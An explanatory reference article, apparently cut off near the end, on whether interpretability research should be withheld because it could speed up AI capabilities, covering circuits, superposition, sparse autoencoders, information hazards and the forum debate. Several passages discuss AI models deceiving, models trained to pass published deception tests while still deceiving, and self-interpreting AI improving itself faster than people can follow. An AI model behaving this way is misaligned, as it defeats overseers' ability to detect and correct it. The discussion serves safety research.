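# Should interpretability methods be withheld because they could speed up AI capabilities?

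## Background: reading trained networks and the idea of an information hazard

Interpretability research explains what a trained model does by examining its internal workings. Many interpretability researchers want to make AI systems safer. Tests of a model's answers cover only the situations the testers thought of, and seeing how the model arrives at an answer might reveal a deception or a hidden skill that the tests miss. The same knowledge may be useful to engineers who simply want a stronger model, so some researchers hold that the best interpretability results should stay unpublished, or be shared only with people who promise not to use them to build stronger models. Others reply that safety research needs these results to be public, and that the results have so far added little to capabilities, the field's word for what AI systems can do.

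### Why a trained network is opaque

A neural network consists of layers of many simple arithmetic units, loosely called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on the result, called its activation. Engineers choose the network's layout, the training data and a measure of error. An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights in many small steps, each chosen to reduce the error. Nobody writes down the rule by which the finished network translates a sentence or adds two numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

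Anyone with a copy of a trained network can read every weight and record every activation, but these numbers come without an explanation of what they mean. People often compare this to having a compiled program without its source code. The comparison is fair only up to a point, because a trained network never had source code that a person wrote and understood.

The difficulty of understanding trained networks also causes practical problems unrelated to safety. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, mentions decisions that the law requires someone to explain, and models that predict DNA and protein data well but give biologists little insight into the patterns behind the predictions.

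Most current language models are transformers, a design with some features that help analysts. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Components called attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, while blocks of neurons transform the information at each position. Every component adds its output to the lists, so the list for a token at any layer equals the token's original numbers plus everything the components have added so far. An analyst can therefore examine what each component contributed.

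### What reverse engineering would mean

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to recover the algorithm a network has learned, part by part. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes three steps: split the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposals.

One small success that they cite concerns modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 makes 2. A network that researchers had trained on sums of this kind turned out to have learned a method from Fourier analysis, the mathematics of waves. It represents a number *a* as an angle *wa* on a dial, by storing the cosine and the sine of that angle. To add *b*, it relies in effect on a schoolbook identity,

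cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos *wa* · cos *wb* − sin *wa* · sin *wb*,

and on the matching one for the sine. Each candidate answer *c* then gets the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the correct sum. The network adds up these scores for several values of *w*, so that the right answer stands out clearly from its neighbours. No engineer had put trigonometry into the program. Full reverse engineering of a large language model would mean explanations of this quality for everything the model does, and nobody has come close to that.

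Researchers mostly look for parts called features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents internally. Barez and colleagues use the colour blue as their example. Suppose a neuron is strongly active on the word "blue" and nearly silent otherwise. If raising or lowering its activation by hand also pushes the model's output towards or away from blue things, it is reasonable to say that the neuron represents blue. Both conditions matter because an activation that merely accompanies blue things might not affect what the model does.

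A circuit is a group of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known example is the induction head circuit, in which two attention heads continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The first head records, at each position, which token came just before. The second finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a document has mentioned "Ms Okafor" once, the circuit helps the model predict "Okafor" the next time it reaches "Ms". Transformers use this circuit to learn from their prompts, and designers of a new architecture took an interest in it, as discussed below.

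Neurons that respond to a single concept, like the one for blue, are not typical. Many neurons respond to several things that look unrelated to a human observer. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. For example, the activations of two neurons can be treated as the coordinates of a point on a sheet of paper. At most two directions on the sheet can be at right angles to each other, so only two features fit without interfering. Three features can still share the sheet if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one of them is active at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1, and readings along the other two give −0.5, which the network can discard by ignoring everything below zero. When all three are active at strength 1, they cancel and every reading is zero. The arrangement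 therefore works best for features that seldom occur together, and it makes each neuron take part in more than one feature.

Real networks have thousands of dimensions instead of two, which leaves room for far more directions that are almost at right angles to each other. Whether they store features this way is still an open question. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is a hypothesis for large language models, and they cite work from 2024 in which neurons came to respond to several concepts even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

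A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing the overlap. It is a second network, trained to split a model's activations into many rarely active features. Its first half converts an activation *h* into a much longer list *z*, and its second half rebuilds an approximation *ĥ* from that list. Training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁,

where the first term measures the error of the copy and the second penalises the total size of the entries in *z*. The number λ sets the balance between them. Under this pressure most entries fall to zero for any given input. On a sentence about a blue sky, a good autoencoder might replace hundreds of active neurons with a handful of entries, perhaps one for colours and one for weather. Researchers then look at the texts that most strongly activate each entry and give it a name. The names can mislead: some entries have no effect on the model's behaviour, and others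 respond to more than the label suggests. Sets of trained autoencoders for several openly available models, among them Google's Gemma 2, are already free for anyone to download.

Probes are older and much simpler than sparse autoencoders. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. To find out whether a language model distinguishes nouns from verbs, a researcher collects its activations on both kinds of words and trains the classifier to tell them apart. If the probe succeeds on new words, the information is present in the activations, though the model may not use it. The researcher also has to know in advance what to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder can find features that nobody thought to look for.

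Some of these methods could help model builders much more than others. A probe that detects nouns seems unlikely to help anyone design a better network, but an account of how transformers learn from their prompts might.

### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He set aside the harm that false information can also do. The paper catalogues these hazards and sorts them in two ways.

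Bostrom first classifies information hazards by how the information is conveyed. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, which can be dangerous without details. The idea of using nuclear fission for a bomb, for example, may be all that a well-prepared developer needs. Bostrom adds that demonstrating that something can be done may encourage others to repeat it. An attention hazard arises when someone points to an especially potent item among information that is already public. His three other modes, which concern imitation, what a message reveals about its sender, and the emotional force of a presentation, have little bearing on interpretability. Idea hazards are highly relevant because an engineer can take a suggestion from an interpretability paper without needing its code, data or detailed results.

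Bostrom's second classification is by the kind of harm. In adversarial hazards, an enemy or competitor learns something and becomes stronger. In development hazards, progress in a field of knowledge gives people new powers that turn out badly, whoever holds them. His main example is early twentieth-century physics, where researchers were mostly pursuing basic questions but their results made the atomic bomb possible. The worry about interpretability is chiefly that it poses a development hazard. Even if nobody reads the papers with bad intent, better understanding could make AI advance faster at a time when nobody knows how to keep very capable systems under control. Bostrom admits that the line between the two groups is vague, and an insight that helped one laboratory overtake another would belong to both.

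Bostrom's catalogue does not include advice on how to respond to a given hazard. He thought that in many cases the best response is to do nothing, because the benefits of information are often so large that society under-invests in it even after counting the harm. He also observed that clumsy attempts to suppress information can draw attention to it, and that restrictions on information have often served special interests. On his account, a researcher can accept that a result is an information hazard and still be justified in publishing it. The decision depends on how large the risk is and what would be lost by withholding the result.

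The short form "infohazard", common on internet forums about AI safety, has caused some confusion. *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), which the small AI safety company Conjecture wrote for its staff and later made public, distinguishes two uses of the word. In one, the information harms the person who hears it, who would rather not have known, as with the mild example of a film's ending. In the other, the information makes a collective disaster more likely if it spreads or reaches the wrong people. Only the second use matters for the publication of research. Conjecture narrowed it further, to information that brings forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. It counted even the news that it was interested in a published technique for faster training as hazardous, which is an attention hazard in Bostrom's terms.

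In the debate over interpretability, the information hazard is the risk of speeding up dangerous AI capabilities. Participants also use the term "capability externalities", borrowed from economics, for increases in AI capabilities that research causes without aiming to. Published knowledge of a model's internals could also help people get around its safeguards, but this is a problem of misuse and security, separate from whether such knowledge accelerates AI.

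Withholding a result means keeping it within one group or a trusted circle, either temporarily or permanently. How much this achieves depends heavily on whether and how soon other people discover the same result independently.

### How the question arose

Conjecture released its policy in July 2022, with rules that sorted projects into secret, private and public ones. That December, a paper introduced H3, a language model architecture that replaced most of the attention mechanism with another way of handling long texts. Its designers credited Anthropic's work on induction heads as an inspiration, so this appeared to be a real case of interpretability research advancing capabilities, which people had previously feared in the abstract. In spring 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published *If interpretability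 research goes well, it may get dangerous*, in which he supported the research but not its indefinite openness. On 21 April, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan followed with *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, a forum post that gathered opinions from several researchers, who disagreed widely. Chan later recalled, in a comment on another post, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, that alarm over H3 on Twitter was one reason for writing it. He and Hobbhahn found no general answer and recommended differential publishing, in which researchers choose how widely to share each result according to its likely effect on safety and capabilities, and show the riskier ones to a few trusted people first.

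## The argument for withholding, premise by premise

Different writers have supplied different parts of the argument for withholding interpretability research. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Good interpretability research reveals the algorithms that trained models have learned.
2. People who know these algorithms can build more capable models.
3. Publishing the research helps capabilities more than safety, because capability work is easier and more people do it.
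4. Withholding the research would prevent much of this gain in capabilities.
5. The safety work that withholding would cost is worth less than the capability gain it would prevent.

The general worry is respectable enough to appear in a review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), which lists capability gains among the risks of the research. Fewer people accept the conclusion that methods should be withheld. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* comes close to accepting it, calling capability externalities a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research, even though it estimates that the two architecture papers it examines will probably not bring powerful AI much closer.

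### Publish now, close later

Soares defends a weaker conclusion, which depends on how far the field has come. In 2023 he guessed that interpretability researchers were not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. He also thought that the field needed to grow and that secrecy would hinder its growth, so he did not ask anyone to stop publishing. If the research goes well, however, he expects the field to stumble on serious capability improvements before it understands models well enough to make a real difference to safety, and he thinks its members will have to start working in private before then. He would still welcome a network across organisations whose members share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities.

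He concedes that research suffers when fewer people see it. He also grants that open publication could in principle improve the odds of a good outcome even while bringing powerful AI closer, though he suspects that in practice it does not. And he says that anyone who wants AI researchers to keep their ideas private should start with work aimed directly at capabilities, long before interpretability.

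A rule of this kind works only if someone notices in time that the dangerous insights are near. Hobbhahn and Chan give a reason to doubt that anyone will. Most findings change little, but a few, such as the original transformer design, change the whole field. A researcher can therefore infer very little about a sixth publication from five harmless ones. Keeping research private also takes preparation. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher and apparently the "Lucius" whose opinion Hobbhahn and Chan collected, pointed out that organisations had hardly any way to discuss sensitive results in confidence. He wanted them to establish confidentiality agreements early, relying only on honour if necessary, because setting them up at the last moment would use up time when it was most valuable.

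### Does interpretability reveal algorithms?

The premise that good interpretability reveals learned algorithms is close to true by definition for mechanistic interpretability, which succeeded in doing this for the network that adds numbers by trigonometry. Language models may contain more valuable algorithms. In a 2026 summary of its paper *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes these models as programs that carry out algorithms people have tried and failed to write by hand for decades. If so, people who extract those algorithms from a model will learn something no programmer has managed to invent.

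Much interpretability research, including work with probes and sparse autoencoders, does not try to explain how a model computes its answer. Goodfire makes a similar complaint about research on activations in general. Its own method instead splits the model's weights into simple pieces, in the hope of revealing the computation itself.

In his contribution to the 2023 post, Bushnaq sets the most demanding standard for real understanding. He thinks a researcher who understood language models well enough for safety could write one by hand in C, an ordinary programming language, without any training procedure, and that it would be roughly as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. He thought the field was nowhere near this. His forum profile lists a July 2026 challenge to write weights by hand for a network that only memorises sequences efficiently, which suggests the field is still far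 from that standard.

By this standard, the premise describes interpretability that researchers hope to have one day. Bushnaq therefore concludes that the tools of 2023 were quite safe to publish, but also that they were not much help to safety.

### Can people use the algorithms to build better models?

Hobbhahn and Chan note that people who understand a system better usually find it easier to improve, as when advances in biology led to better medicine. They describe three ways interpretability could raise capabilities. First, a change meant to make a network easier to read might also make it perform better. Second, a finding might give a designer an idea, as induction heads did for the designers of H3. Third, interpretability tools might speed up ordinary engineering. A developer who can check whether a model has learned a certain concept, or find the circuit behind an unwanted behaviour,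 needs fewer rounds of further training to get the model right. This third use does not require a complete algorithm or a deep insight, so it could become important well before anyone can write GPT-2 by hand.

Bushnaq expects the gains from deep understanding to be very large. He argues that engineers found current designs mostly by poorly informed guesswork, and he sees little sign that these designs are near the limit of what available hardware and data allow. A commenter under Soares's post added that designers have mostly made progress by trying modifications and keeping those that worked, but that each trial costs more as models grow. Designers who can no longer afford many trials would then have more reason to look for ideas in research on how models work.

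Mckernon and Shovelain (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, worry most about AI systems that interpret themselves. A system that better understood its own workings could improve them more easily, perhaps faster than people could follow. Researchers had already used GPT-4 to explain individual neurons in GPT-2. The forum post *Isn't mechinterp basically setting out to build tools for AI self-improvement?* raises the same concern in its title. Mckernon and Shovelain conclude that explanations for human readers are much safer than explanations for AI systems. They also think that learning what an AI values is safer than learning how it plans, because knowledge of how it plans could directly help improve its planning.

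Their main example is less convincing. DeepMind's paper on a model called Chinchilla worked out how the size of a language model should grow with the computing power available, and the company used the result to train a model that beat its competitors. But the researchers compared the performance of many models without needing to look inside any of them, so this is not interpretability in the usual sense. The number of valid examples depends on how broadly interpretability is defined. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* includes the informal study of attention mechanisms and credits it with numerous fundamental improvements. Someone who counts only the recovery of circuits and features will find far fewer examples.

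Several points count against large capability gains from interpretability. Hobbhahn and Chan themselves observe that most past advances came from high-level insight and trial and error, not from a detailed understanding of networks. A commenter under their post argued that many people already struggle to get more out of the training procedure, so someone who is not even trying will rarely succeed by accident. Stephen Casper, another contributor, noted that techniques for making networks more interpretable usually make them perform worse, with some exceptions, such as model-editing tools.

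A designer might also have little use for an algorithm recovered from a model. One network learned to add two numbers on a clock face using trigonometry, which nobody needs for that task. Mckernon and Shovelain give the analysis of that network as an example of work too specialised to have direct applications.

### Does publication help capabilities more than safety?

Supporters of withholding can answer that interpretability has done little for capabilities only because it has been weak so far. Hobbhahn and Chan think its potential effect on capabilities is likely proportional to its usefulness for safety. Better tools give better insights, which serve both purposes. If so, the lack of past harm is not reassuring, because interpretability would also have done little for safety so far.

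A comment under their post gives a reason for expecting this. It is almost certainly also by Bushnaq, because it repeats his example of rewriting a network in C. He regards safety and capabilities as "all one tech tree", a reference to the diagrams in strategy games that show which inventions a player needs before reaching others. Just as quantum mechanics has no separate branches for nuclear bombs and nuclear reactors, he believes the theory of neural networks has no separate branches for building a powerful system and pointing it at a chosen goal. He also suspects that pointing the system is harder and therefore higher up the tree, so that anyone who learned how to do it would already have learned most of what it takes to build the system.

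This last step supports the claim that capability work is easier, which proportionality alone does not establish. If every month of safety progress brings a tenth of a month of capability progress, the two are proportional, but publication still looks attractive.

The other half of the premise concerns how many researchers care about capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan write that most people who work on machine learning either care directly about capabilities or have careers that reward them for caring. A paper at a large conference therefore reaches mainly these readers. James Payor, who commented on the post, described a cycle that he thought he saw repeating, in which research helps people understand their networks better, somebody uses that understanding to build a larger or more complicated network, and the gain in understanding is lost.

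Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. Because far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, publication can speed up interpretability a great deal and capabilities very little. Suppose a paper saves fifty safety researchers a month each and fifty thousand capabilities engineers a day each. The engineers save far more working time in total, but the paper brings safety forward by about a month and capabilities by about a day. On this way of counting, the size of the capabilities field is a reason to publish. It becomes a reason to withhold if a single inventive reader is enough to find a valuable use for the result, because a larger audience is more likely to include that reader.

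People who agree that safety and capabilities gain together still disagree about whether anyone can separate them in practice. Hobbhahn and Chan consider basic insights into networks riskier than probes or the discovery of one more circuit. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who also expects the benefits to be correlated, suggests asking whether a result would directly help someone working on capabilities without adding to the understanding of models. Bushnaq accepts that some insights help safety a little more than capabilities, or the reverse, but doubts that anyone could tell which ones in advance. He thinks researchers would often find out only years after publication. If he is right, researchers have little basis for differential publishing, and Soares's plan to close the research just before the important insights looks hard to carry out.

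Another reply is that capabilities gained through understanding may be less dangerous than capabilities gained through scale. Hobbhahn and Chan imagine a breakthrough on superposition that makes transformers both cheaper to run and easier to read. A world with such models might be safer than one that reached the same abilities by trial and error. But they concede that developers would soon modify the readable design by trial and error and make it less readable.

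Safety also has to do more than keep pace with capabilities. Commenting on a different proposal, to make AI models produce fewer plausible but worthless research ideas, Bushnaq asked what would be gained if people used the improved models equally for safety and capabilities. The gap between the two would stay the same or grow, and the world would have less time to react.

### What secrecy can prevent and what it costs

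Besides Soares's network, people have proposed preventing the gain with confidentiality agreements, lists of trusted organisations and forums closed to the public. Mckernon and Shovelain compare the aim to storing smallpox. The disease had disappeared by 1980, but a few very secure laboratories keep samples because scientists may need them one day. Powerful interpretability insights might likewise be useful if nobody leaks them. Mckernon and Shovelain call the analogy imperfect. One weakness is that hardly anyone could produce the virus without a sample, whereas any good engineer who studies transformers may come up with an idea about them independently.

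Mckernon and Shovelain also suspect that researchers with commercial motives vastly outnumber those who work for safety. They mention this to show that the field would not become much more reckless if the safety-minded people left it. But it also weakens the premise that withholding prevents much, because a large group of commercial researchers will presumably find many of the same things. A commenter under Soares's post noted that the people who agree to slow down are the ones who already worry, so secrecy would increasingly leave the fastest projects to people who do not.

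Two commenters who argued under Hobbhahn and Chan's post still agreed that publication norms matter. One guessed, without a calculation, that these norms could change the speed of capability progress by around 10 per cent. The other accepted that the effect on capabilities could be substantial, but expected a substantial effect on interpretability too and thought the trade-off was bad.

The fifth premise has to outweigh this second effect. In favor of publishing, Hobbhahn and Chan argue that safety is probably a hard problem that needs many people, and that these people can only build on work they can see. Secrecy hurts newcomers most because they have no connections. Publication also exposes mistakes, and expecting to publish makes researchers more careful.

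A commenter known as 1a3orn thought that supporters of secrecy underestimate these drawbacks because they expect interpretability to be solved by one great insight, which a small group could find and keep secret. In 1a3orn's view, interpretability also produces tools, which improve through use and many small changes, as cars did. PyTorch, a widely used software package for building neural networks, improved because thousands of people contributed to it and complained about it. 1a3orn admitted that excellent public tools for looking inside models would probably increase capabilities, but would still prefer a world in which capabilities arrive six months earlier and everybody can inspect their models to one in which they arrive later and nobody can.

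Others would refuse this exchange because they consider time the scarcest resource. Some safety problems may have to be solved in sequence, because each step depends on a concept that the previous one produced. If these steps need twenty years, hiring ten times as many researchers will not get them done in two. Publication brings more people into the field, but that helps little with such problems, and the lost months can't be recovered. The case for openness is stronger for problems that many people can work on at once, and Soares himself counts interpretability among the best research of that sort.

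### Is this just the rule against advancing capabilities?

One objection to the argument as a whole is that the reason it gives for withholding is not specific to interpretability. A commenter under Hobbhahn and Chan's post conceded that a researcher who strongly suspects that a result advances capabilities may well have reason to hold it back. But this is only the general rule "maybe don't advance capabilities", which applies whatever field the result came from. Someone with specific grounds to think that work on nuclear fission could lead to a bomb might have been right not to publish it, but keeping physics secret in general, because some of it might vaguely help someone to build a bomb, would have achieved almost nothing. Casper also pointed out that worries about basic research are not unique to interpretability.

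Another commenter answered that interpretability is an unusually promising place to look for capability gains, and that someone who wanted AGI as fast as possible would do a good deal of it and try to hire Chris Olah, one of the leading researchers at Anthropic. The two commenters, neither of whom had data, then discussed odds for a bet on whether good engineers would name any of Olah's work among the ten most useful things to read.

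A better answer is that safety and capabilities depend on the same understanding of models. The general rule does little harm to safety when it blocks research that only makes models stronger. But if understanding serves both purposes, the rule would also forbid much of the research that safety needs. Interpretability is therefore a hard case for the rule, and deciding it requires comparing the loss with the gain, which is the subject of the fifth premise. Nanda and Casper both recommend avoiding the comparison by not doing most research that would be too risky to publish. That is sensible as long as other work would help safety equally well with less risk, but Bushnaq doubts that there is much such work.

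Aside from any effect on capabilities, publishing interpretability tests for deception could lead developers to train models to pass them, and the models could still deceive in ways the tests do not cover. Hobbhahn and Chan suggest keeping some tests in reserve for this reason, although they consider this risk much less important than the effect on capabilities.

### The trade-off as an inequality

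A simple inequality can show how the premises fit together. It is an illustration devised for this reference, not a model from the literature. It uses five quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| *c* | months by which publishing a result advances capabilities | 1 and 2: if research reveals no usable algorithms, *c* is small |
| *s* | months by which publishing it advances safety | 3, which holds that *c* is larger than *s* |
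| *q* | share of the capability gain that happens even if researchers withhold the result, through rediscovery or leaks | 4, which requires a low *q* |
| *k* | share of the safety gain that survives withholding, because trusted people can still use the result | 5, which is easier to defend if *k* is high |
| *v* | months of capability delay that one month of safety progress is worth | 5, which is easier to defend if *v* is low |

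Publishing a result, compared with withholding it, adds (1 − *k*)*s* months of safety progress. In terms of capability delay these are worth *v*(1 − *k*)*s* months. Publishing also brings capabilities forward by an extra (1 − *q*)*c* months. Researchers should therefore withhold the result if

(1 − *q*)*c* > *v*(1 − *k*)*s*.

The fifth premise is, in effect, that this inequality holds. The third matters less than it seems to, because the decision depends only on the part of each gain that secrecy would change. A result may help safety more than capabilities and still be worth withholding, if a trusted circle can get nearly all the safety benefit from it and outsiders are unlikely to find it. Hiding a result that mainly helps capabilities is pointless if competitors will have it next month. The general rule against advancing capabilities in effect sets *v* to zero, giving no weight to the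 safety work that secrecy would prevent.

Proportionality has a surprising consequence. If *c* = *as* for some fixed number *a*, then *s* appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

*a*(1 − *q*) > *v*(1 − *k*).

The size of the discovery has dropped out, so if the other quantities stay the same, a minor finding and a major one deserve the same treatment. Proportional growth alone therefore cannot justify publishing now and withholding later. Soares's position holds only if something else changes as the field advances. Capabilities might start to gain faster than safety once the research reaches problems that engineers care about, which would raise *a*. A trustworthy network would raise *k*, and the difficulty of the research affects both *k* and *q*. Secrecy may also have drawbacks that hardly depend on the result, such as slower growth of the field and the trouble of running closed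 channels. These would outweigh the benefit of hiding a minor result, but perhaps not a major one.

The inequality treats both publishing and withholding as final, but researchers can still publish a withheld result later and can't take back a published one. This is a reason to wait when *c* is very uncertain, and none of the five symbols represents it.

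## What the difficulty of reverse engineering changes

Both sides of the debate accept that trained networks are hard to reverse engineer. Supporters of secrecy can argue that outsiders will therefore need a long time to repeat a discovery, while supporters of publication can argue that the problem needs many people and that researchers still struggling with it have little to hide. Some of this disagreement comes from different meanings of "hard", which have different consequences for secrecy. The word may mean that the work takes a lot of labour, that no efficient procedure exists even in principle, or that engineers can improve models with less effort by trial and error.

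### Labour

To find a circuit, a researcher usually starts from one narrow behaviour, such as continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The researcher then identifies the components that matter by replacing the activations of one component at a time with activations from a different input and recording which replacements change the answer. Working out what those components compute still requires studying weights and activations closely by hand, and *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) described the process as labour-intensive even though newer methods automate parts of it.

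The results of this work are often unreliable. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), the methods that worked on large language models generally required researchers to specify the algorithm beforehand. Such a method can confirm a guess but will rarely find an algorithm that nobody had thought of, which is the kind that would help a designer most. Researchers who analysed the same behaviour in different ways could also find different circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites later work in which an automated method produced markedly different circuits when the researchers only paraphrased the prompts.

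Researchers also have to redo much of the work for each new model. In May 2024, Anthropic announced that it had found millions of features in Claude Sonnet. Its researchers said that finding all of the model's features might take more computing power than training it had, and Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) added that every model might need its own catalogue of features. A catalogue of one company's model is therefore of limited use to a competitor with a different model. If laboratories want to withhold something, the method for producing catalogues is the more valuable secret because it works on both models.

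### Computational intractability

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether any efficient procedure for finding circuits could exist. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, which are plain stacks of neurons and also a component of transformers. One of their problems concerns sufficient circuits, sets of neurons that reproduce the network's output without help from the rest. Given a network *M*, an input *x* and a number *u*, the task is to find a circuit *C* of at most *u* neurons such that

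*C*(*x*) = *M*(*x*),

or to report that none exists. Anyone can check a proposed circuit by running it and comparing the outputs. Finding one by brute force means searching through the subsets of the network's neurons, and a mere 100 neurons have more than 10³⁰ subsets.

Adolfi and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that no NP-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The problem is harder still if the circuit must match the network on every possible input, because even checking a proposed circuit is then infeasible in the worst case. Considering only shallow networks or small circuits does not help in general. If most computer scientists are right, no polynomial-time procedure can guarantee a circuit within a fixed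 number of neurons of the smallest. Similar results hold for finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output.

Some more modest tasks are easy. One is finding what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the network's output and contains at least one neuron known to be indispensable to the circuit. Suppose a researcher switches off the neurons in a fixed order, and the network gives a different output once they are all off. The output must change at some point in the order, and the researcher can find such a point by testing the halfway point and repeatedly halving the range that must contain a change. This takes about twenty runs for a network of a million neurons. The neurons still active just before the change form the circuit, and the next one in the order is indispensable, though many of the others may be superfluous. It is also easy to find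 neurons that respond strongly to every example of a concept and weakly to every counterexample, since this only requires running the network on them.

The theorems imply less about real networks than the word "intractable" suggests. They show that no efficient procedure works on every network, but trained networks may not be among the hard cases. Finding the best possible weights is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet engineers routinely train networks because good weights are enough. Adolfi and colleagues accept that training might produce a structure that makes circuits easier to find, although they thought the evidence available to them pointed against it. They also say their results should not paralyse the field. The theorems concern finding circuits of a given kind, which is only part of understanding a network, since someone could find the smallest circuit for a behaviour and still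 not know what it computes.

The theorems are more useful for explaining past disappointments. One well-known automated method removes a component if doing so barely changes the model's behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so nobody should expect it to find minimal circuits reliably, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this is why such circuits often contain unnecessary parts, or match the model on the test data but fail elsewhere. Researchers have since looked for methods with proven guarantees, but most circuit discovery still relied on rules of thumb when *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) appeared.

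Adolfi and colleagues do not discuss publication, but their work implies fairly directly that the harder a circuit is to find, the more effort publishing it saves others. For a single input, a circuit can be hard to find but easy to check, so a reader can get with little effort what took its discoverer a long search.

### Harder than trial and error

If reverse engineering takes more resources than trial and error to get the same improvement, laboratories that only want stronger models have little reason to do it. Published research could still help them, because they may need fewer resources to use a result than to find it themselves.

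Suppose an improvement takes ten years of a researcher's time to find by reverse engineering, two years to find by trial and error, and a month to apply once published. No laboratory would choose to reverse engineer it. But if somebody else did and published the result, a laboratory could apply it in a month instead of spending two years on trials. Withholding the result would prevent that acceleration, but only until somebody found the improvement by trial and error. If trial and error could never have found it, the improvement would stay secret much longer.

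The value of secrecy depends on whether others will reach the same gain, and they may do so without learning why it works. A laboratory that knows nothing about a circuit can still find by chance the design change that researchers would have found by studying the circuit.

Applying a result may also require much less than full reverse engineering. Goodfire's *intentional design* describes the company's long-term plan to use interpretability to design models, and gives work on reducing hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, as a very early example. The company denies that it wants to write networks by hand. Bushnaq's standard for real understanding, writing something like GPT-2 without training it, is therefore higher than commercial usefulness requires.

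### What follows from difficulty

Difficulty slows rediscovery if everything else stays the same. In a simple model, *n* outside groups are looking for a result, and each has a small chance *r* of finding it in a given year. The result then stays secret for about 1/(*nr*) years on average. With ten groups and a 5 per cent chance each, that is two years. If the problem were hard enough to halve *r*, the result would stay secret for four years, but doubling the number of groups to twenty would bring that back to two. Predicting how long a result will stay secret therefore also requires an assumption about how many groups are looking, and AI agents may greatly increase that number.

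One group's success is also some evidence that the others are more likely to succeed than they seemed. A team that has just solved a hard problem has usually used tools that other teams have too, so the problem may have become easier than people think.

A hard field can produce something valuable early on, as the work on induction heads may have done, so the difficulty of reverse engineering does not show that current methods reveal little worth hiding. To show that, one has to look at what researchers have found and what others could do with it. If there is very little to hide, secrecy would also deprive safety research of very few results, though it could still slow the field's growth.

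The difficulty of reverse engineering is a reason to involve many contributors only if the work can be divided. Labelling 300,000 neurons can be split among 300 people who take a thousand each, but adding people barely helps with an intractable search. If every additional neuron doubles the search, a thousand times as many searchers can handle only about ten more neurons. Even when the work can be divided, secrecy is a serious obstacle only if the trusted group is too small to do it, and a large company with good AI tools may be big enough.

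The labour that reverse engineering takes is the strongest reason for openness, while the difference between finding and checking is a reason for secrecy. We can't settle the question without knowing how hard the work currently is, and estimates of that have changed a great deal since 2023.

### The setbacks of sparse autoencoders

In a July 2024 Anthropic update, Chris Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have called superposition the most important open problem in mechanistic interpretability. Sparse autoencoders had seemed to offer a way around it. They had separated the overlapping features of small networks, and the work on Claude Sonnet suggested they could do the same for large ones.

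Over the following year, much of this optimism disappeared. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes what went wrong. Different teams that mapped the same model reported different results. Features that had looked precise turned out to be vague. One labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to religion. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, the maps generally worked no better than simpler methods.

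In their survey, Barez and colleagues list several technical failures of autoencoders. Some entries in an autoencoder never become active, and others duplicate one another. Feature splitting breaks one concept into several narrower ones. In feature absorption, the entry for a general concept fails to activate on some cases because a more specific entry covers them. For example, an entry for words that begin with S might not activate on "snake" because the entry for snakes already covers it. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points can also produce different features, which makes it doubtful that either has found the model's own parts. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin says that autoencoders consistently fail to eliminate neurons' mixed meanings, even when they reconstruct the activations very accurately.

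These setbacks support the view that there was little to hide. Secrecy could also have made them harder to discover. In 2023 a cautious laboratory could reasonably have considered sparse autoencoders an important breakthrough and kept them to itself. Other teams could not then have mapped the same models and noticed that their maps differed, so the laboratory might have relied on the method for longer than was justified.

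### Are the neurons readable after all?

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that researchers had given up on individual neurons too early. He had helped create the view he now rejects. At OpenAI, he co-wrote an influential study of circuits in 2020 and started a project that used GPT-4 to explain GPT-2's neurons.

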